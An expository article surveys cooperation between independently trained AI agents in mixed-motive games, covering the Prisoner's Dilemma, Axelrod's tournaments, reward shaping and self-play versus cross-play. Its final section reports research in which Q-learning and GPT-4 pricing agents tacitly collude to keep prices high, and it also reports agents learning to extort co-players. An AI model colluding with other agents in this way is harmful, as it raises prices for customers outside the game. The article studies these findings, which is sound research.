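# Cooperation between independently trained AI agents in mixed-motive settings

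## Mixed-motive games and independent training

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. When two agents act in the same environment, the result for each depends on what the other does. Their goals may coincide, as when two robots carry a table together, or conflict completely, as in chess. In mixed-motive games, which fall between these extremes, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent both gain from a deal, but they have opposite goals for the price. Two self-driving cars that meet at a narrow bridge both need to avoid a crash, but each would save time by going first.

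Different developers may have trained the agents in a mixed-motive game, at different times and without agreeing on how the agents should behave. Whether the agents cooperate depends on both the game and their training. Most of the terms for describing these games come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

Mixed motives are the norm. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) considers the simplest class of games, in which two players each have two actions and rank the four possible outcomes. This class contains 144 distinct games, and the vast majority involve some common interest.

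### Three standard games

The best known of them is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games with its structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each of them freedom for testifying against the other. Silence is the cooperative move (towards the accomplice, that is) and confession is defection. With numbers for payoffs, where higher is better and Row's payoff comes first, the game looks like this:

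| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models in games of this sort, uses the same numbers and explains that a player who cooperates gives up 1 unit and the other player gains 2.

A best response is the policy that earns a player the most against given co-players. If Column cooperates, Row earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore Row's best response to either move and, by symmetry, Column's. A promise to cooperate does not change this, because a player who believes the other's promise still earns more by breaking its own.

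A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only one in this table. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. Mutual defection is the only cell that is not Pareto-optimal, since moving from 1, 1 to 2, 2 would help both players. The two lopsided cells are Pareto-optimal because any change from 3, 0 hurts the player who has 3, so a Pareto-optimal outcome need not be fair. A game like this, in which each player gains by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does, is called a social dilemma.

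In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who tries for the stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Neither hunter gains by abandoning a partner who hunts stag, so the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the other will do. With these payoffs, a hunter should go for the stag only if the chance that the other will do the same is at least three in four.

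The public goods game extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to groups. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues use, each player holds one unit and may put it into a common pot, which grows by half before the players divide it equally. Each unit in the pot returns only half a unit to the player who gave it. If all contribute, each ends with 1.5, and if none do, each keeps 1. A lone free-rider gets 2 while the two contributors get 1 each. Retaliation is less targeted here than between two players, because a player who stops contributing to punish a free-rider also deprives every other contributor of half a unit.

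### Playing more than once

Most dealings happen more than once, and repetition lets each player respond to what the other did last time. The best way to play then depends heavily on whether the players know when the game will end. Suppose both know that round 100 is the last. Cooperating in that round can't influence later play, so both defect. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. People do not play this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, except in the last few rounds, they treat long games of fixed length much like games whose end they cannot foresee.

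To take away the known last round, let each round lead to another with probability δ (delta). Suppose one player follows a rule of permanent retaliation, often called grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. What should the other player do? Steady cooperation earns, in expectation,

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects 3 once. After that the retaliator always defects, and the best reply is to defect as well, for 1 per round:

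3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation does at least as well as defection when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. A player who defects gains one unit now and loses one unit in every later round, and at δ = 1/2 the players can expect one later round on average. Above that threshold, two players who both follow the rule are in equilibrium and cooperate throughout. The threat is credible because once both have started defecting for good, neither gains by stopping alone. A larger temptation or a milder punishment would raise the threshold.

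Under permanent retaliation, one mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is more lenient. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. With the payoffs in this table, it needs the same threshold. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation gets 3 and then 0, instead of the 2 and 2 from steady cooperation, and the two are worth the same when δ is 1/2.

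Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had each program play all the others, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament against 13 other entries. It also won the second, which had 63 entries, even though all the entrants had seen the results of the first. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defected first, retaliated promptly, was willing to resume cooperation, and was easy for other programs to predict.

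In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns. A more elaborate relative by Otto Borufsen, which Axelrod had ranked third, won about 31 per cent, so different random numbers could well have produced a different winner. The field was also unusually cooperative, with programs cooperating in 75 per cent of moves on average, and many entrants had written theirs with tit-for-tat in mind. When Knight and colleagues added 209 strategies from later research, the best of the original entries came 16th, and most of the strategies above it had been tuned by optimisation algorithms.

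Errors also hurt tit-for-tat. It dropped out of the top ten when one move in a hundred was flipped at random. When two copies play each other, a single error makes them take turns punishing each other. Over a long game with occasional errors, their average payoff in the table above falls from 2 to 1.5, the same as if both chose every move by coin toss. The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. A formula by Per Molander, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives one half as the right share to forgive with these payoffs. Forgiving more than that lets less forgiving players take advantage.

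The folk theorem, so called because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it, gives a more basic reason not to look for one winning strategy. According to the theorem, if the players are likely enough to meet again, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as each player averages more than the others could hold it to by punishing it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma above, that minimum is 1. Full cooperation gives both players more than that, and so does an arrangement in which Column always cooperates and Row defects in every third round, with permanent mutual defection as the penalty for any departure. Row then averages about 2.33 and Column about 1.33. Column is treated worse than Row but still does better by accepting the arrangement than by refusing it. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, however likely another round is.

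Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not lead players to choose it. They still have to arrive at the same equilibrium, and they may disagree about which one they want. In a bargaining problem, for example, several equilibria benefit everyone, but the players prefer different ones. Agents that learned together have had the chance to settle on an equilibrium. Independently trained agents have not, so the multiplicity of equilibria accounts for much of their difficulty in cooperating.

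### Agents that learn

Tit-for-tat is a policy, a rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed. A person wrote tit-for-tat by hand, but a reinforcement learning agent finds its policy by trial and error: it acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its parameters to collect more reward in future. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard objective, the expected sum of rewards with later ones counting for less. The factor that shrinks later rewards plays the same mathematical role as δ above, so an agent whose training heavily discounts the future is in the position of a player who will probably never meet its partner again. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward.

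Learning alongside other learners is harder than learning alone. Whenever one agent improves its policy, the environment changes for all the others, a problem known as non-stationarity. A strategy that worked against the agent's old policy may fail against the new one.

An LLM agent uses a large language model to make its decisions. It usually receives the rules, payoffs and history of play as text and replies with a move, rather than learning the game from rewards. Its training text will have included a good deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas a reinforcement learner with random initial parameters starts without any knowledge of the game. That knowledge does not necessarily make an LLM agent cooperative. When Tewolde and colleagues had six current models play one-shot social dilemmas with no mechanism to support cooperation, the models defected throughout. An LLM agent can also adapt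 to a co-player during a game through in-context learning, which uses the observed history and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Agents trained from scratch can acquire this ability too if their policy has a memory.

### What "independently trained" can mean

Agents are independently trained if they trained without the agents they will later meet and without any agreement between their trainers. Researchers use the term for very different degrees of separation between agents, and a good result at one degree is only weak evidence that agents will do well at the next.

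The smallest separation between independently trained agents is a different random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, including the initial parameters and the actions the agent tries early on. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different policies. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses "independently trained" in this sense for five runs of one driving method. The runs share code and rewards, and in practice one team chose everything about the agents.

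Agents may also be trained with different algorithms. Each agent still pursues its own payoff in the same game, but the agents may differ in learning rule, amount of memory or selection of practice partners. Such differences can matter more than a difference in random seed, because an algorithm may systematically favour one kind of equilibrium. Axelrod's tournaments were a version of this case with hand-written programs, although the entrants in the second tournament, who wrote their programs separately, had all studied the results of the first. Knight and colleagues think this common reference point helps to explain how well the programs cooperated.

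Agents trained by different developers can also have different aims. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes two companies that each train a system to negotiate for them and deploy it without coordinating with the other. Each company chooses its own rewards, and perhaps its own idea of a fair deal. Better training does not remove these differences, since each system may be doing exactly what its developer wanted.

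Any of these pairs may or may not keep learning after they meet. If both policies are frozen, a mismatch at the start may last for the whole game. If the agents adapt, they stop being independent at the first encounter, because each then learns partly from the other's behaviour. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) studies agents that adapt both within an episode, from the observed history, and across episodes, by updating their parameters. Adaptation can repair a poor start, but it can also let a co-player exploit the agent that adapts. In the same experiments, agents that trained against a fixed in-context learner learned to extort it.

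### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play pairs copies of one agent, or agents that trained together, while cross-play pairs agents that trained separately. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) describes the usual way to measure cross-play, which is to have every pair in a population of independently trained agents play without further learning and record each pair's average return in a matrix. If agents are also paired with themselves, those self-play scores lie on the diagonal.

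A high score on the diagonal is little guide to the scores in the rest of the matrix, as two policies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma show. The first, permanent retaliation, cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for ever. The second uses a greeting: it defects in round 1, then cooperates from round 2 onwards if its partner also defected in round 1, and otherwise defects for ever. It also answers any later defection with permanent defection. Against its own copy, the greeting policy loses one unit in the first round and then earns 2 per round. Each policy is in equilibrium with its copy once δ reaches 1/2, so self-play gives no incentive to change either one. When the two are paired, the retaliator cooperates in round 1 and the greeting policy defects. Each move triggers permanent defection by the other policy, so both earn 1 per round for the rest of the game, although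 each would have cooperated with its own copy.

Self-play can also hide weakness. An agent that cooperates unconditionally earns a perfect 2 per round with its copy and 0 against a defector. It is exploitable, meaning a selfish co-player can gain at its expense, but self-play will never reveal this because its copies never try to exploit it. An agent that has only played itself may never have seen a defection, and if so, its response to one is an accidental result of its training. Du and colleagues therefore want an agent that will meet strangers to reciprocate with like-minded partners and withstand attempts to exploit it. They regard exposing agents to sufficiently diverse behaviour during training as a core difficulty.

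The gap between self-play and cross-play scores has to be measured, and it can be small. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* compared the two because separately trained drivers might have settled on habits peculiar to their own run. Cross-play between seeds closely matched self-play in both success rate and driving realism for every pair of cities tested. This is reassuring about differences between seeds, but it does not show how a car would fare among the cars of a rival company that had rewarded, say, more assertive merging.

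Cross-play scores need careful interpretation. One number per pair is enough in a game of pure common interest, because both agents receive the same payoff, but in a mixed-motive game the average doesn't show what each agent received. A pair in which one agent exploits the other in every round averages 1.5, and so does a pair that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The score also depends on who else is in the population, as the additions to Axelrod's tournament showed, so an agent can score highest among cooperators and do badly in a less cooperative population.

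### The origins of cooperative AI

Researchers on multi-agent systems had studied cooperation for decades, and Sarit Kraus argued in 1997 that they should study mixed motives as well as pure common interest. Cooperative AI became a named field in 2020, when Allan Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind and others at Oxford and the University of Waterloo, proposed it in a long agenda. The schedule on NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI* (2020) workshop page lists Thore Graepel and Dafoe as presenting "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" on 12 December.

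Dafoe and colleagues argued that AI research had focused on the wrong games. Its celebrated successes, in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, came from contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games are mathematically convenient but offer no opportunity to learn to cooperate. Using keywords as a rough guide, they estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics. They wanted research on four things that cooperation draws on: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and institutions such as norms or legal systems. They also warned that some of the same skills can help agents exclude or coerce others.

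They distinguished this work from AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what its human principal intends. Alignment concerns the "vertical" relation between a principal and an agent, while cooperative AI concerns the "horizontal" relation between agents whose principals want different things. Success at one does not ensure success at the other. If two agents each maximise their own principal's payoff in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, both principals get 1 when they could have had 2.

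Dafoe and colleagues also argued that timing matters, because cooperation depends heavily on established conventions and precedents, and AI systems that spread through society with poor ones might lock them in. This was largely a forecast in 2020. LLM agents have since made it more pressing, because one general-purpose model can now act for many owners in situations it wasn't trained for. Tewolde and colleagues point to work on such agents in commerce between agents, financial trading and diplomacy. Evaluation has lagged behind. Among the hundreds of benchmarks tracked by three popular leaderboards in April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues found only two that dealt with multi-agent systems, and one of those tested knowledge about finance. Their own benchmark tests mechanisms such as contracts and mediators, which change the game so that selfish agents have a reason to cooperate.

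## What happens when each agent learns only for itself

A naive learner maximises its own reward and treats its co-players as a fixed part of the environment. This is the easiest way to build an agent that will interact with others, because any method for training a single agent will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, naive learners usually end up defecting against each other. Under the payoffs from the previous section (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), a player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

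### Why naive learners defect

Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability q, whatever the learner does. Cooperating earns 2 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so 2q on average. Defecting earns 3 with probability q and 1 otherwise, which comes to 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Defection is ahead by exactly 1, however cooperative the co-player is. A learner that cooperates with probability p can therefore expect

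p × 2q + (1 − p)(1 + 2q) = 1 + 2q − p.

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, estimate how expected reward changes with each policy parameter and adjust the parameters to increase that reward. Here the slope of expected reward with respect to p is −1 for all p and q, so each update lowers p on average. Training a neural network changes p indirectly, through the network's parameters. If the network produces p by passing a number θ through the S-shaped logistic function, the slope with respect to θ is −p(1 − p), which is still negative but close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. An agent that starts out almost certain to cooperate therefore drifts towards defection slowly at first and then faster.

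If the co-player is a naive learner too, q falls for the same reason. Cooperation still raises the co-player's payoff by 2 and lowers the learner's by 1, but the learner's gradient includes only the change in its own payoff. This holds for any kind of agent that trains on its own reward in such a game, including a language model.

Repetition changes the calculation only if the co-player's behaviour depends on the learner's. Say the co-player cooperates with probability a after the learner has cooperated and with probability b after it has defected. Cooperating now costs 1 and raises the chance of cooperation in the next round by a − b. Each act of cooperation by the co-player is worth 2 to the learner, so cooperating pays when

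2δ(a − b) ≥ 1,

where δ is again the probability of another round. Tit-for-tat has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives the familiar threshold of δ = 1/2. A half-hearted reciprocator with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 would need δ to be 2.5, which is impossible. However long the game, the gap between a and b has to exceed one half before cooperation is the best response.

At the start of training, an agent with random parameters barely responds to what its partner did, so the gap is close to zero and both agents begin by learning to defect. It is hard for them to learn to reciprocate first, because an agent that cooperates more often after its partner cooperates gives up 1 each time and benefits only if the partner already reciprocates. As cooperation becomes rarer, the agents also get less experience of what follows it. An agent could avoid mutual defection by considering how its own behaviour affects what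 its partner learns (opponent shaping), but a naive learner by definition does not do this.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested agents that each learned only for themselves, under conditions that favoured cooperation. Their policy-gradient learners played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could remember one round. Each game began as if both players had just cooperated and had only a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. A policy with this memory could represent both tit-for-tat and permanent retaliation. Even so, the agents reliably learned to cooperate only when the temptation to defect was so low that cooperating was the better move in a single round, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma.

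They contrast this with evolution, where cooperation can spread from a small start. A few tit-for-tat mutants in a population of defectors lose one round to each defector but gain over many rounds when they meet each other. Cooperation can't start this way between two learners that adjust in small steps and meet only each other.

### A partner that changes while the agent learns

Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites had met the same difficulty two decades earlier in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996). They used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation. After every move, it shifts the relevant estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. All the Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but they all struggled when the opponent was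 another Q-learner.

An estimate formed early in training stays accurate against a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat, but non-stationarity can make it false against another learner. If its partner explores at random early on, an agent may learn that cooperation earns little and keep that estimate long after the partner has become willing to reciprocate. Sandholm and Crites also note that the second learner, unlike tit-for-tat, had no built-in policy that encouraged cooperation. The agents that coped best used longer histories, stored their estimates in lookup tables rather than recurrent neural networks, and explored for longer. These details also matter for pricing algorithms, discussed below.

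### Dilemmas that unfold over time

In a payoff table, cooperating is a single move, but outside one an agent has to learn how to cooperate, and defecting may be easier or harder to carry out. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies games that include this difficulty. These games are played over many steps, and whole policies, rather than single moves, count as cooperative or defecting. To check that a game qualifies as a sequential social dilemma, the researchers train some policies of each kind, let them play each other, and enter the average rewards in a two-by-two table, which must satisfy the conditions for an ordinary social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must yield more than mutual defection, more than being exploited, and more than the average of exploiting and being exploited. There must also be a motive to defect,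 either greed (exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with it) or fear (mutual defection yields more than being exploited).

In the game Gathering, two players on a grid collect apples worth 1 each, which grow back after a delay. Each can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hits earn no reward, but removing the other player leaves all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired most where apples were scarce or removed players stayed out for a long time. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both receive a larger reward if they are both near when one of them catches it. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for joint captures was bigger or the radius that counted as near was wider.

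Gathering and Wolfpack can both yield the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to which behavior is harder to learn. Aiming a beam at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while hunting in a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player must value the future to benefit from cooperating, but in both of these games the agents that discounted the future less defected more. In Gathering, at least, the likely reason is that an agent must spend effort removing a rival before it benefits.

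Three more environments recur in this literature. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, studied groups of five in two of them. In Cleanup, players collect apples from a field. Waste builds up in a separate area of water, the aquifer, and slows the growth of apples until, above a certain level, none grow. Each episode starts just above that level, so someone has to leave the field and clean the aquifer before anyone can collect apples. Cleanup is a public goods game, like the common pot of the previous section, except that contributing takes time and travel.

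In Harvest, the dilemma is whether to hold back from picking apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 5 per cent chance of regrowing an apple if at least three apples remain nearby, 2 per cent if two remain, 0.5 per cent if one remains, and no chance if none do. A player who strips a patch bare gains in the short term but destroys the patch for everyone. In both games, players can fine each other with a beam that reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Ordinary selfish learners failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

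The Coin Game, introduced by Lerer and Peysakhovich, is closer to the original Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, each with a colour, move on a five-by-five board where coins of either colour appear. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The pair does best if each collects only its own colour. In 100 training runs, selfish learners ended up taking every coin they could.

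New benchmarks still use these environments as reference points. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) positions its twenty mixed-motive environments against Gathering, Wolfpack, Cleanup and Harvest, and lets researchers run the same game with private, cooperative or intermediate rewards. Changing the reward in this way has been the main method for getting independent learners to cooperate.

### Changing the agent's reward

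The most direct remedy is to train an agent on a weighted sum of both payoffs, with weight w on its partner's and 1 − w on its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the slope that was −1 becomes −(1 − w) + 2w = 3w − 1, which is positive once w exceeds one third. With equal weights, cooperation is the better move against any co-player. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of agents on the sum of both rewards in the Coin Game, and these agents learned not to take each other's coins. In test games of fixed length they earned 68 each, compared with 2 each for selfish pairs.

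Agents can earn a high total return but divide it unequally. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, trained four agents on their average return in Cleanup and found that one mostly cleaned while another monopolised the apples. Their method changes the update rather than the reward. Each agent computes one gradient for its own return and one for the group's. When the two conflict, it follows the gradient of whichever return is currently lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other. This lowered the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all receive the same, from 0.56 to 0.22 in Cleanup. In a Coin Game where 15 of the 16 coins belonged to one player, it fell from 0.47 to 0.01.

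Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues took from behavioural economics, makes an agent dislike unequal rewards. The agent loses some reward for every co-player who is ahead of it and some for every co-player who is behind, which are rough models of envy and guilt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if an agent loses g for each unit by which it is ahead, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 3g and cooperating earns 2, so cooperating is better once g exceeds one third. Against a defector, defecting still earns 1 and cooperating 0. Guilt above that threshold therefore turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the agent cooperates only if it expects the other to.

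In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents found a solution in which two of them regularly removed large amounts of waste. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, but it did in Harvest, where envious agents fined those who took too much. Part of the effect is due to timing, because the harm from overharvesting comes long after the act, while the envy and guilt signals come almost at once. The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed them. The result may not carry over to every version of the games, since inequity-averse agents earned poor returns in Kim and Sycara's four-player variants of both.

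Other researchers have rewarded agents for influencing what others do, on the theory that influence helps agents coordinate. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, included one such method, by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, in their comparisons. In the Coin Game, agents trained with it learned to take fewer of their partner's coins but never stopped taking them entirely. This may be because a reward for influence does not distinguish between getting a partner to cooperate and getting it out of the way.

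Tang and colleagues' own remedy is learned punishment. Each agent first trains a second network to predict which of a co-player's actions would hurt it most, and counts an action as a defection if the network gives it more than an even share of probability. The agent then fines defections in proportion to their severity, which also lowers its own reward, and punishes less often if earlier fines have not reduced defections. Their analysis of a five-player public goods game shows why this can work. Each unit a player contributes triples in the pot and returns 0.6 to that player, a loss of 0.4. If all four co-players fine a free-rider by f, contributing a unit is better than keeping it by 4f − 0.4, so gradient updates move the player towards contributing when f exceeds 0.1. In simulations, full cooperation required a fine of 0.3, or 0.2 if punishing took little from the punisher's reward. In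 the Coin Game, the method brought a collective reward of 24.6, compared with practically zero when the researchers replaced the trained predictor with a random network.

### When the co-player's trainer has not adopted the remedy

Almost all of these results come from groups in which every agent received the same treatment. A developer who builds an agent for the open world controls only that agent, so the decisive test is how it does against a co-player trained only to maximize its own reward. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran this test in the Coin Game. The table gives the average total reward of the agent in each row against the agent in each column. They designed the conditional agent, which is explained below.

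| | Shared-reward agent | Selfish agent | Conditional agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-reward agent | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Selfish agent | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| Conditional agent | 69 | −14 | 63 |

The shared-reward agent ends at −56 against a selfish agent because it keeps leaving its partner's coins alone while the selfish agent takes everything. Training both agents on a shared reward solves the dilemma between them, but the four numbers in the upper left corner form another Prisoner's Dilemma, between the developers choosing how to train them. If the rival developer chooses a shared reward, a developer gets 109 by training a selfish agent and 68 by also choosing a shared reward. If the rival trains a selfish agent, the developer gets 2 by doing the same and −56 by choosing a shared reward.

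In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) showed that making one agent care about the other's reward can be enough to produce cooperation in a two-player stag hunt. The prosocial agent is readier to hunt, its selfish partner learns that hunting brings a higher reward, and both reach the outcome they prefer. The selfish partner has no reason to exploit that readiness, as it would in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The result was less dependable in larger groups. One prosocial agent helped a great deal when it was at the centre of a star-shaped network. But when all five agents were linked to one another, or when the least effort in the group determined everyone's payoff, even many prosocial agents sometimes failed to help.

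Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" and found that they succeed only when they make up a large share of the group. Envious agents did much better. In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to produce sustainable harvesting, although the other four had ordinary selfish rewards. But those four were still learning, so fines could change their behaviour, and each fine reduced the target's reward by fifty times as much as the user's. The group also lost a large part of its harvest to fines.

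Learned punishment can also make selfish learners cooperate, but it too depends on their learning. Facing selfish learners, Tang and colleagues' agent punished heavily at first and then less as they became cooperative. Facing agents programmed always to defect, it gradually stopped punishing, which spared it further losses but did not produce cooperation. The setting also favoured punishment, because the researchers chose the fines to cancel the gain from defection. Taking a coin worth 1, for example, could bring a fine of 1.1. In their public goods game, a lone punisher who gave up 0.7 to impose each fine of 0.7 could make it worthwhile for the other four to contribute, because each would lose only 0.4 by contributing. The punisher would lose 2.8 in each round in which all four defected and gain 2.4 per round once all four contributed, so it would benefit overall only if they learned quickly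 enough.

Self-play results can also be misleading. In one control experiment, removing the feature that makes an agent stop punishing when punishment doesn't work barely changed the Coin Game score among copies, which was 24.617 compared with 24.628 for the full method. The feature looked useless because copies soon learned to avoid punishment. Its absence showed only against fixed defectors, when the agent kept giving up reward to impose fines that achieved nothing.

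Kim and Sycara's guarantees of improvement and fairness assume that every agent uses their method. Their agents also learn each other's rewards, which a rival company would have little reason to report truthfully, or at all.

The conditional agent in the table does better because it can switch between two policies. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained one on the shared reward and the other on the selfish reward. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from cooperation. If the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, then returns to cooperation. This adapts tit-for-tat to games where no single move counts as defection. The agent loses 14 to a selfish agent, far less than 56, and a partner earns 65 by cooperating with it but only 32 by being selfish. New learners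 trained against it learned to cooperate, whereas those trained against the unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it.

The method still requires both agents to agree on what counts as cooperation. In the Coin Game, the policy with the highest joint reward is an obvious choice, and it divides the gains evenly. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that when there are several ways to share the gains, the agents face a coordination problem that the method does not solve.

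### Pricing algorithms: naive learners that cooperate

Two firms that sell similar products are in a kind of social dilemma. Both earn more if both charge high prices, but each gains by undercutting the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found in simulation that pricing algorithms that learned separately charged prices above the competitive level, so naive learning does not always lead to defection.

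Researchers let Q-learning algorithms set prices in a repeated market. In the basic version, two identical firms each used an algorithm that chose from 15 prices, observed both firms' prices in the previous period and received its own firm's profit as reward. The algorithms could not communicate and were not instructed to collude. After hundreds of thousands of periods or more, they settled on prices well above the competitive level. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 is the monopoly profit, average profits were between about 70 and 90, depending on how fast the algorithms learned and how much they explored. In a representative setting, the average was 85 with two firms, 64 with three and 56 with four.

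To test what kept the prices up, Calvano and colleagues then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and over several more periods both returned to roughly their earlier prices. In nearly all cases this punishment made the original price cut unprofitable. The same pattern of reward and punishment supports cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, except that here the algorithms gradually returned to cooperation instead of retaliating permanently.

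The result is consistent with the derivation above, which concerns a co-player that ignores what the learner does. These algorithms remembered the last prices, placed a high value on future profits, and explored for a very long time using lookup tables. Sandholm and Crites had identified long exploration and lookup tables as helpful in 1996. With long exploration, each algorithm can find by chance, before the estimates settle, responses that discourage the other from undercutting.

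Economists disagree about whether high prices set by learning algorithms count as collusion. In the strict sense, a high price is collusive if the firms sustain it by a threat that makes undercutting unprofitable. Algorithms could also arrive at high prices because they have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. Under some assumptions, Q-learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can settle into cooperation that is not a Nash equilibrium, so high profits alone are weak evidence of collusion in the strict sense.

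Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, traced much of the effect to how the algorithms learn. A standard Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged, so a low price that did badly while the rival was also trying low prices can keep its poor estimate for a long time. When the algorithms also worked out what other prices would have earned, prices were much closer to the competitive level. However, the punishment that Calvano and colleagues observed is hard to explain as a failure to learn. Profits in their simulations also fell when the algorithms placed less value on the future, as expected if the threat of punishment keeps prices high. Both explanations can be right for different algorithms. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to examine how an algorithm responds to a price cut, since the price level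 is the same in either case.

The algorithms of Calvano and colleagues had separate rewards and estimates, but they learned against each other from the start, which limits what the results show about independent training. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) took algorithms that had learned to collude and matched them with rivals they had not trained with. Collusion consistently broke down because each policy had adapted too closely to its original partner. It became robust when the researchers restricted the strategies the algorithms could learn. Firms could therefore make collusion between separately trained algorithms robust by coordinating on their design, and the researchers suggest that regulators should watch for this.

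Language models don't need such a long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 periods. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, yet prices rose above the competitive level. Small differences in the prompt's wording affected prices. Agents reminded that undercutting brings more sales set lower prices than agents without the reminder, though still above the competitive level. The agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. Both sellers ran on the same model in the main experiments, so this too is closer to self-play than to an encounter between independently trained agents. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, found that the tendency to collude differed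 between models and grew when sellers could message each other.

Cooperation between these agents harms their customers. If the two sellers are the players, a shared high price is mutual cooperation and may well be Pareto-optimal. The payoff table leaves out the buyers, who pay more, and some of whom go without a product they would have bought at a competitive price. A benchmark that scores agents by their joint reward would count this collusion as a success. The remedies described above could even produce it by design, since two sellers trained on the sum of their profits would learn to charge the monopoly price.

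## Agents that account for how their co-players learn
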